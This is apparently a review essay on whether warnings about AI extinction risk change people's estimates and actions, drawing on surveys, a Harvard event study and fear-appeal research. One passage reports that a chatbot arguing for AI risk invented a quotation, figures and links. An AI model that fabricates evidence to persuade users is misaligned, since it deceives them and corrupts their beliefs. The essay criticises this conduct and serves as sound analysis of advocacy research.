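# Do warnings about AI risk change behaviour? The evidence on persuasion about existential risk

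## What would it mean for a warning about AI to work?

Warning-based activism means trying to prevent a harm mainly by telling people that it is coming and how bad it would be. Campaigners have used it against nuclear weapons and climate change. It is also the main method of people who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. In recent years they have published open letters and books, given interviews, marched, and publicly resigned from AI companies. A warning could count as working if it changes what people believe, how much they worry about AI compared with everything else, what they do with their own time and money, or what a government or company does. Evidence about one of these effects is often poor evidence about the next.

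### The danger and how people put a number on it

Activists call the danger existential risk. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines this as a risk that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes. Humanity might also stagnate permanently, reach technological maturity in a form that is bad beyond repair, or reach a good position and later ruin it permanently. An AI takeover that left people alive but never again in charge of their future could therefore qualify. The word "premature" matters because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction as such cannot be the catastrophe.

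P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. The term began as insiders' slang but has spread. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for theirs, according to the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The number is a degree of belief, because no one can compute it from a record of past AI catastrophes, and it depends heavily on the question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked an audience how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and told them to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely unimpeded. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*,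 reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger's figure should not be compared with the audience's answers, because it has a deadline, covers only extinction, and contains no assumption about what governments will do.

A warning can work and still lower someone's overall P(doom), because that estimate includes the chance that governments will interfere. Someone who hears a warning and concludes that governments will now step in may lower their overall estimate, while their estimate for an unimpeded industry stays the same or rises.

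### Why advocates chose to warn

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. They gave up that theory, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem, or how to make such a system pursue goals that are good for people. It then spent most of two decades doing technical research and building a research community. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2023 MIRI moved policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, and they had found the public and policymakers more receptive to talk of extinction than they had thought possible. They still rated policy work very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan they knew of was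 even less likely to.

MIRI (2024) then explained how its warning is meant to work. Its objective is to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) worldwide. MIRI argues that ordinary lawmaking would weaken any strong bill into a compromise, and that legislators will pass and enforce adequate laws if, and only if, they come to understand that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone, including their own children. This is a bold claim, because it makes belief both necessary and sufficient for action. It could be wrong on either count, since legislators might believe the warning and still not act for fear of a rival country or a lost election, or might act without believing it because their voters insist.

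Other advocates had more modest aims. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their worst fears and to show them how many others shared those fears. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". On that view, warning people is partly a duty, whether or not it changes anything.

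Four warnings, or groups of warnings, come up again and again in the debate:

- In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, signatories called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not.
- In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic declared in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
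- Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, argued that an artificial superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth.
- In 2026 the warnings came from inside the companies, in a July letter from more than 1,300 employees, in public resignations, and in open letters such as Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*.

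The people behind these texts had different aims. The pause letter made a specific demand with a time limit, so anyone can check whether the labs met it. The one-sentence statement made no specific demand, and its backers hoped to make AI risk a respectable subject. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote of rallying enough "key decision-makers and regular people" to take AI seriously, an aim somewhere between the other two.

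### The steps from message to result

Between the publication of a warning and a safer world lie at least seven steps.

| Step | What changes | What a researcher could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Being reached | A person sees or hears the message | Sales, views, web searches, recall in a poll |
| Believing | The person thinks the danger more real or more likely | P(doom), agreement with a statement |
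| Ranking the issue high | AI moves up among the problems the person cares about | Answers to "what are the most important problems?" |
| Intending to act | The person plans to do something | Stated willingness to sign, give or vote |
| Acting cheaply | The person does something that takes a minute | Signatures, clicks, shared posts |
| Acting at a cost | The person gives up money, time or prospects | Donations, weeks of volunteering, a changed career |
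| Institutional change | A government or company does what it otherwise would not have done | Laws, budgets, halted projects |

Researchers measure attitude outcomes (belief, ranking and intention) by what people say after a message, and behavioural outcomes (signing, donating and working) by what people do.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems a person thinks most important. It differs from belief, because a respondent can agree that AI extinction should be a global priority, agree the same about six other threats, and think about none of them when voting. Ranking the threats would force the respondent to choose between them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference decides policy. According to the paper, elites and institutions settle the outcome among themselves when the public ranks an issue low, which it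 expects to favour the technology industry in the United States, but politicians must respond to the public when the issue ranks higher. The authors work for advocacy and policy organisations and present this argument as a case for mobilising the public, so it is better read as a hypothesis about AI than as an established fact.

The effect of a warning can shrink quickly between belief and action. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a documentary reaches a million people. One viewer in ten is convinced, one in ten of the convinced puts AI among their top concerns, and one in ten of those gives money. The film has convinced 100,000 people and produced 1,000 donors. A researcher who measured only belief would report a great success, while a fundraiser might be disappointed.

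The pause letter is a real case of the same gap. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, but no pause followed. Its organiser, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) points instead to a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls showing public concern. All of these came after the letter, but they also came after the release of ChatGPT, which might have caused them without the letter. Organisers can nearly always find some step at which their warning succeeded, so it helps to choose the step that will count as success before looking at the results.

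The steps do not have to come in order. A person may sign a petition because a friend asked and come to believe in the cause later. Persuading one well-placed official may matter more than reaching a million viewers. MIRI describes the early steps as a loop in which someone hears about the danger on a talk show, looks up a website or a book, grows more concerned, and subscribes to a newsletter that keeps reminding them of it. MIRI's staff admit they find it hard to measure how well any of these channels works.

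Who hears the warning also matters. Most members of the public have little direct power over AI, so they have to act on their concern through votes, donations or pressure. Experts have often heard the arguments already and have their own reasons for rejecting them. MIRI does not expect to win over a large majority of recognised AI experts, and does not think it needs to. Officials can act, but they answer to constituents and worry about other countries. For company staff, disbelief may not be the obstacle. Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic, writes that people who trust their own company more than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. By that reasoning, a more frightening message could make an employee build faster.

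Advocates disagree about which of these groups to address first. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague who recorded her dissent in MIRI's strategy document, expected more from technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision makers in the labs than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Advocates also disagree about tone. *Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes incrementalists who think that moderation preserves access to universities, industry and government, and a MIRI camp that thinks the public is tired of cautious, pre-tested language. Both camps could be right, since they have different audiences in mind.

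### How researchers measure the effect

In a survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers. One group might read a warning about extinction while another reads an unrelated article. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand, so any later difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the message. This is the best way to isolate a text's effect on beliefs. But researchers pay or ask people to read something they might otherwise have scrolled past, and usually question them minutes later, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have read the message on their own, and often doesn't show whether the change lasts. Participants may also change their answers because they guess what the researcher hopes to find, which is called a demand effect. Guessing is easy when a question about AI catastrophe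 follows three paragraphs on the subject.

A before-and-after study puts the same questions to the same people twice. Kestin and Soares did this at a public book event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. The study observed listeners at a real event, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how far their answers would have moved after an hour of talk about something else. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin and Soares note that attendees may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk, which anonymous polling reduces but does not remove. All the questions concerned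 attitudes and background, so the study does not measure the later steps in the table.

The answer scale can also misstate how much a listener's view changed. The Harvard audience chose among seven ranges, and each range was scored at its midpoint. A listener who moved from 4% to 6% crossed a boundary and counted as a rise of 10 points, while one who moved from 41% to 59% stayed within a range and counted as no change.

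Field experiments also use random assignment, but in ordinary life. A campaign could post a leaflet to a random half of the addresses on its list, then count who comes to a meeting or sends money. These experiments provide the best evidence on behaviour, but they are expensive, and the actions that matter most are rare. If one recipient in ten thousand changes career, even a large trial will probably miss it. Researchers also cannot randomly assign warnings to a few hundred comparable national governments. To study institutions, they must use documents, timing and testimony to infer what would have happened without the warning, and their conclusions are always less certain.

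Polls show what a population thinks, and repeated polls with the same wording can track how its views change over the years, but they are poor at explaining why. For example, the pause letter and GPT-4 appeared in the same month, so a poll taken afterwards cannot separate the effects of the letter from those of GPT-4.

The results often use percentage points, which measure the difference between two percentages. A rise from 20% to 25% is five percentage points, although it is also a relative increase of a quarter. The average change in P(doom) can mislead, because a mean increase of five points might come from everyone's estimate rising by five points, or from one person in ten raising theirs by fifty while the rest do not change. An activist would face a very different audience in each case.

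Reporting effects in standard deviations (SD) lets readers compare studies that use different scales. Researchers take the average answer of the group that saw the message, subtract the average of the group that did not, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a difference of five points is an effect of 0.2 SD. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a difference of 0.3 points is the same size. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD means that about 58% of the people who saw the message score above the average of those who did not, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The spread depends on who took part, so the same five-point shift is a larger SD effect in a like-minded audience than in a divided one.

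## Do warnings raise people's estimates of the danger from AI?

People's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rise by a few percentage points, on average, just after they read or hear a warning. The evidence for this is weak, because most of the tests had no comparison group, several of the testers were campaigning about AI risk, and some of the texts were tested on only about 25 readers. In the two studies that counted how many participants changed their estimates, more than 60% gave the same answer before and after.

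### Estimates before and after an article, a video or a talk

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten batches of 50. Alexia Georgiadis wrote the study, and Otto (2023) summarised it in *Paper Summary*, a post on an online forum. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading one news article or watching one video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

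The study also reports that between 26% and 64% of participants, depending on the article or video, became more "aware" of the risk, with an average of 40%. These percentages come from participants' rankings of the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next hundred years, not from their estimates of P(doom). Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it up, and grouped those who moved it down with those who did not move it.

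This measure counts only the people who move AI up the list, so it can never be negative. If an article had no influence but one in five people happened to move AI up and one in five happened to move it down, the article would still score 20%. The score may also be inflated because people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will have AI in mind when asked to list threats of extinction. Given these biases, the score looks low. The Existential Risk Observatory reports that only about 7% of participants in its first round of surveys had named AI beforehand, so nearly everyone could have moved it up, but on average 60% did not. The rise in the average estimate is better evidence because it takes falls into account as well as rises.

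In April 2023 the group repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. Average estimates rose by 4 to 11 points. The largest rise followed Yudkowsky's essay in *Time* calling for AI development to be shut down, and the smallest followed a Fox News article and another essay in *Time*. The group suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more, but a Fox News video raised estimates about as much as an article in *The Economist* did. With only 50 people per item, differences of a few points may be due to chance. The median moved less for four of the seven items, including CNN's interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, than for the others, which suggests that a few people with very large increases account for much of the average rise on those four.

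Kestin and Soares found a rise of similar size at the Harvard book event, where the average estimate went from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 stayed put. If the event had no influence, and people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, so lopsided a split would occur about once in 8,500 tries. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, although social pressure remains a possible one. Newcomers to the subject moved most:

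| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups started with similar estimates, so the experts' estimates did not stay the same simply because they were already near the top of the scale. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Hearing an hour of unfamiliar arguments may lead people to rate their earlier knowledge lower, and this effect may have been strongest in the people most struck by the talk, which could explain part of the pattern. The experts' result rests on two people out of ten, too few to support any conclusion about experts.

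Listeners also became more confident in their answers, especially those who had known little beforehand, and the people whose estimates rose tended to be the ones whose confidence rose. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were really updating their beliefs. It may be, but a fluent speaker can make an audience more worried and more certain whether or not the arguments are sound. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 never took the second. If bored or unpersuaded listeners were more likely to skip it, the average rise overstates the effect on the whole audience.

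### What a comparison group would remove

A comparison group answers the same questions before and after reading a different text, and researchers subtract its change from that of the people who saw the warning. For example, if estimates of the danger rose by seven points among people who read the warning and by three among those who read the other text, the warning would account for four of the seven points. The other three might come from people thinking harder about the question the second time, forgetting their first answer, or trying to please the researcher.

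How much to subtract depends on what the comparison group reads. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, people who chatted with an AI system about something unrelated showed essentially no change in their belief in a conspiracy theory. Answering the same question twice may therefore not change people's answers much. But unlike an unrelated chat, an article on extinction hints at which answer would please the researcher. A stricter comparison would use a text that looks like a warning but contains no reason to expect a catastrophe.

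*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll that came close to doing this. AI Impacts, a group that also surveys AI researchers, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered", read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. Ten of the arguments were real. The eleventh had the same introduction, which presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the rest said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

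In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and 65% did not change them. Among those who read a real argument, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 points. In a group of 500, about 100 people would have raised their estimates and 75 would have lowered them. If the arguments had no effect and those 175 people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5% before they treat a result as more than chance, so the poll is consistent with a small real effect or with none.

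The music argument raised estimates more than two of the ten real arguments did. But only about 45 people read each argument, of whom perhaps nine raised their estimate and seven lowered it, so two or three different answers could have changed the ranking. The top of the ranking is uncertain for the same reason. The arguments that did best were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people misusing catastrophic new tools, followed by arguments about AI systems as dangerous new agents. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did not check the analysis carefully for errors.

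Participants also rated how compelling they found each argument, and the music text ranked third highest. One participant gave an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate of the danger from 26% to zero. A reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that people could sensibly call the music text compelling without seeing any threat in it, because it makes a good case that AI will help produce music. If so, the ratings are a poor measure of whether an argument raises anyone's fear of AI, and campaigners who choose messages by how convincing people find them may choose the wrong ones.

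The appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst at raising estimates. The wording probably explains much of this. The text told people that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, but the average participant had started at 24% and the median participant at 11%. Someone who dropped from 20% to 15% after reading that experts say 5% has moved toward the experts' view. The result suggests that quoting a number below the audience's own estimate can lower that estimate. It doesn't show that the public ignores experts.

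Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a more conventional design on people who work or study in AI. The survey randomly assigned each of them one of three warnings or a neutral *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but too little for Field to conclude that the warnings had any effect, and the neutral article drew similar responses. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided. A study of that size would probably miss an effect of 0.2 SD, so it rules out large changes in opinion but not small ones.

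Much larger effects appear when researchers ask people how much a text persuaded them. Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four texts about catastrophic risk from AI, which took about three minutes to read, and then asked how it had affected their concern. 79% said they had become more concerned, and 21% said "much more". About 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family. Wilson did not ask for estimates of the danger beforehand or give a comparison group a text on another subject.

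Four in five of Wilson's readers said their views had moved in the direction the text argued for, while only one in five of AI Impacts' participants gave a higher number the second time they were asked. The texts and samples differed, but the questions probably account for much of the gap. "Yes" is the easy and polite answer when people who have just read a warning are asked whether it made them more concerned, whereas giving a different number requires them to remember their first one and decide to change it.

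The study does not show that short texts can shift public concern, although Wilson concludes that it does, citing an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228. Cohen's f measures how much the average results of the four texts differed from one another, and those differences could be due to chance. It does not measure how concerned the same people would have been after reading nothing. A story about humans gradually losing control scored highest and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally scored lowest, but the study was too small to establish that order.

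Campaigners also use methods that do not measure belief. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk in July and August 2026. The firm found that a storyline in favour of safety guardrails worked with all four groups when it began with present troubles, such as lost jobs and harm to children, and ended with catastrophe. Such sessions help a campaign choose words its audience likes, but people can like a message without thinking catastrophe more likely.

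### The effect of listing counterarguments

In the first round of its poll, AI Impacts printed some counterarguments beneath each argument. Of the people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates of the danger, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates had said they found the argument fairly compelling, which puzzled the pollsters until they removed the counterarguments and estimates rose overall.

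Only 28 people changed their estimates, with 21 lowering them and 7 raising them. If the combined text had no effect, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur slightly more than 1% of the time. By this measure, the small round is stronger evidence that a balanced text lowers estimates than the main round is that a one-sided text raises them. However, AI Impacts compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments or not, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed to the result.

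People might have lowered their estimates because the objections were good, or because they took the mere presence of objections as a sign that the danger was doubtful. A reader of AI Impacts proposed testing this by printing a reply after each objection. If estimates rose again, people would have been responding to whichever side they read last.

At the Harvard event, Kestin argued against Soares, among other things, that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience's estimates still rose. But Soares was there to answer each objection, and the audience had chosen to come, so we cannot tell from the two results whether his replies made the difference.

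Outside a survey, people who hear that AI could kill everyone will soon hear someone else call the idea nonsense. A test in which participants read only the warning measures its effect before anyone disputes it. Advocates would have a harder time if the forty people in AI Impacts' early round were typical, because the average reader of a fair summary of the debate would then come away less worried than before.

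### How the answer format changes P(doom)

AI Impacts had some people type their estimate, some drag a slider, and some press a button marked with a range. Those who used buttons gave substantially lower initial estimates. The pollsters suspect that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable. People who typed a number had to think of such low figures themselves.

Answers given with sliders moved more in both directions. This may have little to do with people changing their minds, because it is hard to put a slider back exactly where it was without remembering the number. Buttons should have hidden small changes, since one button covered everything from 5% to 25%, but people switched buttons about as often as they changed a typed answer. AI Impacts had no explanation for this. Many of the changes may have been large, or many people may have answered without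 much thought both times.

Researchers must then turn each range into a single number before they can calculate an average, and their methods differ. AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean, the square root of the two endpoints multiplied together, which gives about 11% for a range of 5% to 25%. Kestin and Soares used midpoints, so the same answer would have counted as 15%, about four points higher.

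The answer options at Harvard also differed in ways that might have encouraged higher answers. Kestin and Soares offered three options above 60% but only one below 5%, which they labelled "very unlikely or impossible". An attendee who thought the risk was one in a thousand had to choose the same option as someone who thought it was one in 25. The questions differed too. The Existential Risk Observatory's question, unlike the other two, had a deadline and covered only extinction. These differences make the starting averages of 13.5% in the Observatory's surveys, 24% in AI Impacts' poll and 50.5% at Harvard almost useless for comparing populations.

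The numbers people give may also not match what they believe. One reader of AI Impacts' results thought the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. People who answer 11% in a survey may mean only that the danger is neither absurd nor likely. If so, a shift from 11% to 13% would be a change in how they express a vague feeling.

### Why some people reject the 2023 statement

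Many people who are unmoved by a warning still think AI could do harm. Survey researchers asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI risk, and why. Among the 342 who disagreed, the most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more, while 23% said AI would not cause extinction and 22% said it was not a threat yet. About 9% thought humans would always keep control of AI, and a similar share pointed to its benefits. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction, though advocates have often feared this would be the main objection.

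The statement sets AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which encourages respondents to compare it with other problems. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but nuclear war is more urgent can reasonably disagree with the statement. Respondents often mentioned climate change, which the statement leaves out. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43% said that other problems came first, compared with 28% of older respondents.

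These answers suggest that campaigners need arguments about priority and timing more than arguments that raise people's P(doom). A better argument that AI could kill everyone might answer the 23% who doubt extinction, but it would not address the larger group who would rather deal with something else first, or give those who say "not yet" a reason to act early. However, people don't always know why they believe things. A respondent who dislikes the statement for some other reason may cite climate change because it sounds more acceptable, and answering that objection would not then change their response.

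### Chatbots that argue for the risk

Unlike an article, a chatbot can respond to each user's doubts. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (Mikhail Samin, 2025) introduced a chatbot that argues that AI threatens to kill everyone. After a message, it asks users to rate how helpful the reply was, from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 out of 10 and an average of 4.46. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, the non-profit behind the chatbot, displays both figures on its website under the words "This approach works".

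The ratings cannot support that claim. The scale mixes helpfulness with persuasion, so someone who learned something but didn't change their mind might give a 5. At least one person who gave a zero already agreed. Users choose whether to give a rating, and Samin concedes that those who do may not be typical. The data also include no estimates from before the conversation and no control group that talked about something else.

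A critic who tried the chatbot found that it had attributed an invented figure and quotation to a real paper, and that its links did not work. Samin replied that it does make up links and survey details, but that such questions rarely come up and most conversations are about the arguments themselves. A user persuaded by a fabricated survey would still count as a success on the rating scale.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* describes a design that would suit the subject better. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. They measured belief before and after, then told people where the chatbot had deceived them and had it correct its false claims. A version for AI risk would recruit people who are undecided about extinction and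 give half of them a chatbot that argues the risk is overblown. The comparison would control for the effect of simply talking about AI for ten minutes. It would not control for the wish to please the researchers, because each group could guess what its chatbot was meant to do. Since chatbots can also talk people into false beliefs, a large shift would not show that the chatbot had a good case.

Other studies have compared kinds of warning in larger samples. For example, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, an Oxford master's dissertation, tested emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans.

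### How long the change lasts

The Existential Risk Observatory, AI Impacts, Kestin and Soares, Wilson and Field all questioned participants for the last time right after the reading, video or event, so they did not measure whether any effect lasted. In its first study, the Observatory says that, according to previous research, about half of such effects tend to persist, but it did not check this for its own participants. If half of its 6.8-point rise persisted, about 3.4 points would remain. Some of that may not be due to the warning, because the study had no comparison group.

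Lasting changes in belief are possible in principle. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* describes experiments with more than 2,000 people in which a conversation with a chatbot weakened belief in a chosen conspiracy theory by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Those conversations addressed each person's own reasons for believing, so they may have had a more lasting effect than a news article about a distant danger would. Cost probably wouldn't prevent researchers from testing whether the effects of AI warnings last, since Wilson recruited 80 of his participants through a paid survey site for $125.71.

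## Does frightening people help or hurt?

On average, a frightening message moves people slightly toward what it recommends, and further if it also gives them reason to think the recommended action would work. Nearly all the evidence comes from health campaigns, where people can lower their own risk by quitting smoking or getting vaccinated. Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone has no such step to take, and researchers disagree about how fear affects people in that position.

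A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to frighten people into taking a recommended action. Much of the disagreement is about efficacy, people's belief that the action would work (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

### From Janis and Feshbach to the extended parallel process model

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach compared messages that aroused different amounts of fear. The mildest message changed attitudes more than the most frightening one, and its effect held up better. Simpson (2017), in *Appeal to fear in health care*, lists three defences that Janis and Feshbach identified: people stopped paying attention, became hostile to the speaker and rejected the arguments, or avoided the subject by forgetting the message, losing interest or playing down the danger. Such results led psychologists to theorise that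 fear motivates people up to a point, after which more fear has the opposite effect.

Research in the 1960s complicated this picture, because very frightening messages produced stronger intentions to act than mild ones, though not more action. In 1970 Howard Leventhal proposed that a frightened person has two problems, the danger and the fear, and can work on either. Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, published in 1975, paid less attention to the emotion and more to the person's reasoning about the threat and the remedy. Kim Witte combined the two approaches in 1992 in the extended parallel process model, which describes a sequence of judgements. The examples here come from Teye-Kwadjo (2022), in *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?*

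1. The person judges the threat. They ask how bad it would be ("COVID-19 can kill me") and whether it could happen to them ("I can contract COVID-19"). If the threat seems trivial, they ignore the message and the process stops.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and judge efficacy. They ask whether the recommended action would help ("Staying at home can reduce my risk for COVID-19") and whether they could do it ("I can stay at home").
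3. If they think they can avert the threat, they deal with the danger by accepting the message and acting on it.
4. If they think they cannot, they deal with the fear instead, and reject the message.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) lists avoidance, denial, suppression and reappraisal as ways people can deal with fear. Someone frightened by a warning about AI might reduce their fear, but not the danger, by no longer reading about the subject, calling the danger hype, pushing it out of mind, or deciding that engineers are bound to find a fix.

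The model therefore predicts that the same increase in fear can make people try harder if they trust the remedy, but avoid thinking about the threat if they see no remedy. If this is right, a campaign that raises people's P(doom) without giving them anything useful to do could make them less willing to act.

### The dispute over the evidence

Researchers have tested this prediction mainly through meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. In an influential meta-analysis from 2000, Witte and Mike Allen concluded that fear appeals change attitudes, intentions and behaviour, especially when they come with strong efficacy messages. They warned that the appeals may backfire on people who don't believe they can avert the threat.

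*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average effect of fear appeals was 0.29 SD. It was 0.43 SD for messages that included an efficacy statement and 0.21 SD for those that didn't. The team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

Two years earlier, Peters, Ruiter and Kok had applied a stricter test in *Threatening communication*, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. Six studies qualified. A stronger threat changed behaviour by 0.31 SD when efficacy was high and had no reliable effect when efficacy was low. Raising efficacy changed behaviour by 0.71 SD, but only when the threat was high. In 2018 Gerjo Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues argued that fear appeals work only in rare cases and that belief in them rests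 on a misreading of the evidence.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated the two kinds of efficacy. It pooled 158 comparisons of intentions and behaviour, leaving out attitudes, and found an average effect of 0.31 SD. Fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the recommended action worked, but telling people that they could do it made no detectable difference. The analysis is not an independent check on the 2015 one, because Albarracín worked on both and the new search added only 15 comparisons.

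| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Outcomes | Effect of fear with efficacy information | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Threatening communication* | 6 studies | Behaviour | 0.31 | No reliable effect |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons | Intentions and behaviour | 0.35 (response efficacy) | 0.18 |

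The researchers in the table agree that fear works when people believe in the remedy, but disagree about whether fear alone does some good, does nothing, or does the harm that Witte's model predicts. An analysis of six studies could easily miss a modest benefit. The larger analyses recorded what each message said about efficacy, which may differ from what the audience believed. A leaflet on tooth decay, for example, doesn't need to explain that brushing works, since readers already know. Many messages classed as "without efficacy" probably reached people who felt capable of acting, so the figures of 0.21 and 0.18 may overstate the benefit of fear alone when a threat leaves people feeling helpless.

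A harder test is a message that casts doubt on the remedy, such as a leaflet warning that people can catch HIV even while using a condom. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons using messages like this, and the frightening message still had an average effect of 0.23 SD in the recommended direction. That counts against the prediction of harm, although 17 comparisons are not many.

Individual experiments support either side. In one study of a message about bulimia, fear shifted behaviour by 1.40 SD in the recommended direction when the message called the action easy, and by 0.60 SD in the opposite direction when it called the action difficult. Each figure is based on 22 people. In another study, with 40 people per comparison, fear raised intentions by 1.42 SD with no efficacy message, but by only 0.75 SD with a message saying that the action worked.

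Simpson objects that the average of 0.29 SD merges attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Tannenbaum's team did report behaviour separately in the 2015 analysis, though Simpson says otherwise, and the results were mixed. Messages that stressed both how bad the threat was and how likely it was to strike the reader changed behaviour, with a plausible range of 0.24 to 0.63 SD. For messages that stressed only how bad the threat was, the range was −0.08 to 0.42 SD, so they may have had no effect on behaviour.

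Simpson's other objection is stronger. Most of the studies compared a frightening message with a milder one or with none, so they show that more fear works better than less, but not that fear works better than practical advice. In a 2014 review of sixty years of research, Ruiter and colleagues concluded that messages designed to build people's confidence that they can act effectively improved health behaviour more than messages designed to frighten them.

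"Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence", the 2018 attack on fear appeals by Kok's team, drew at least seven published commentaries, and the dispute has not ended in agreement. Teye-Kwadjo sees a consensus forming against fear appeals and cites four responses as independent support for Kok's team. However, one of the four is the team's own rejoinder, and another, "Ignoring theory and evidence", looks from its title like a retort to the original paper.

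### What people do outside the laboratory

Vaccination should suit fear appeals well because it is a single act, most people can manage it, and it protects the person who does it. Tannenbaum's team found that fear had about twice the effect on one-time actions (0.43 SD) as on actions people had to repeat (0.21 SD).

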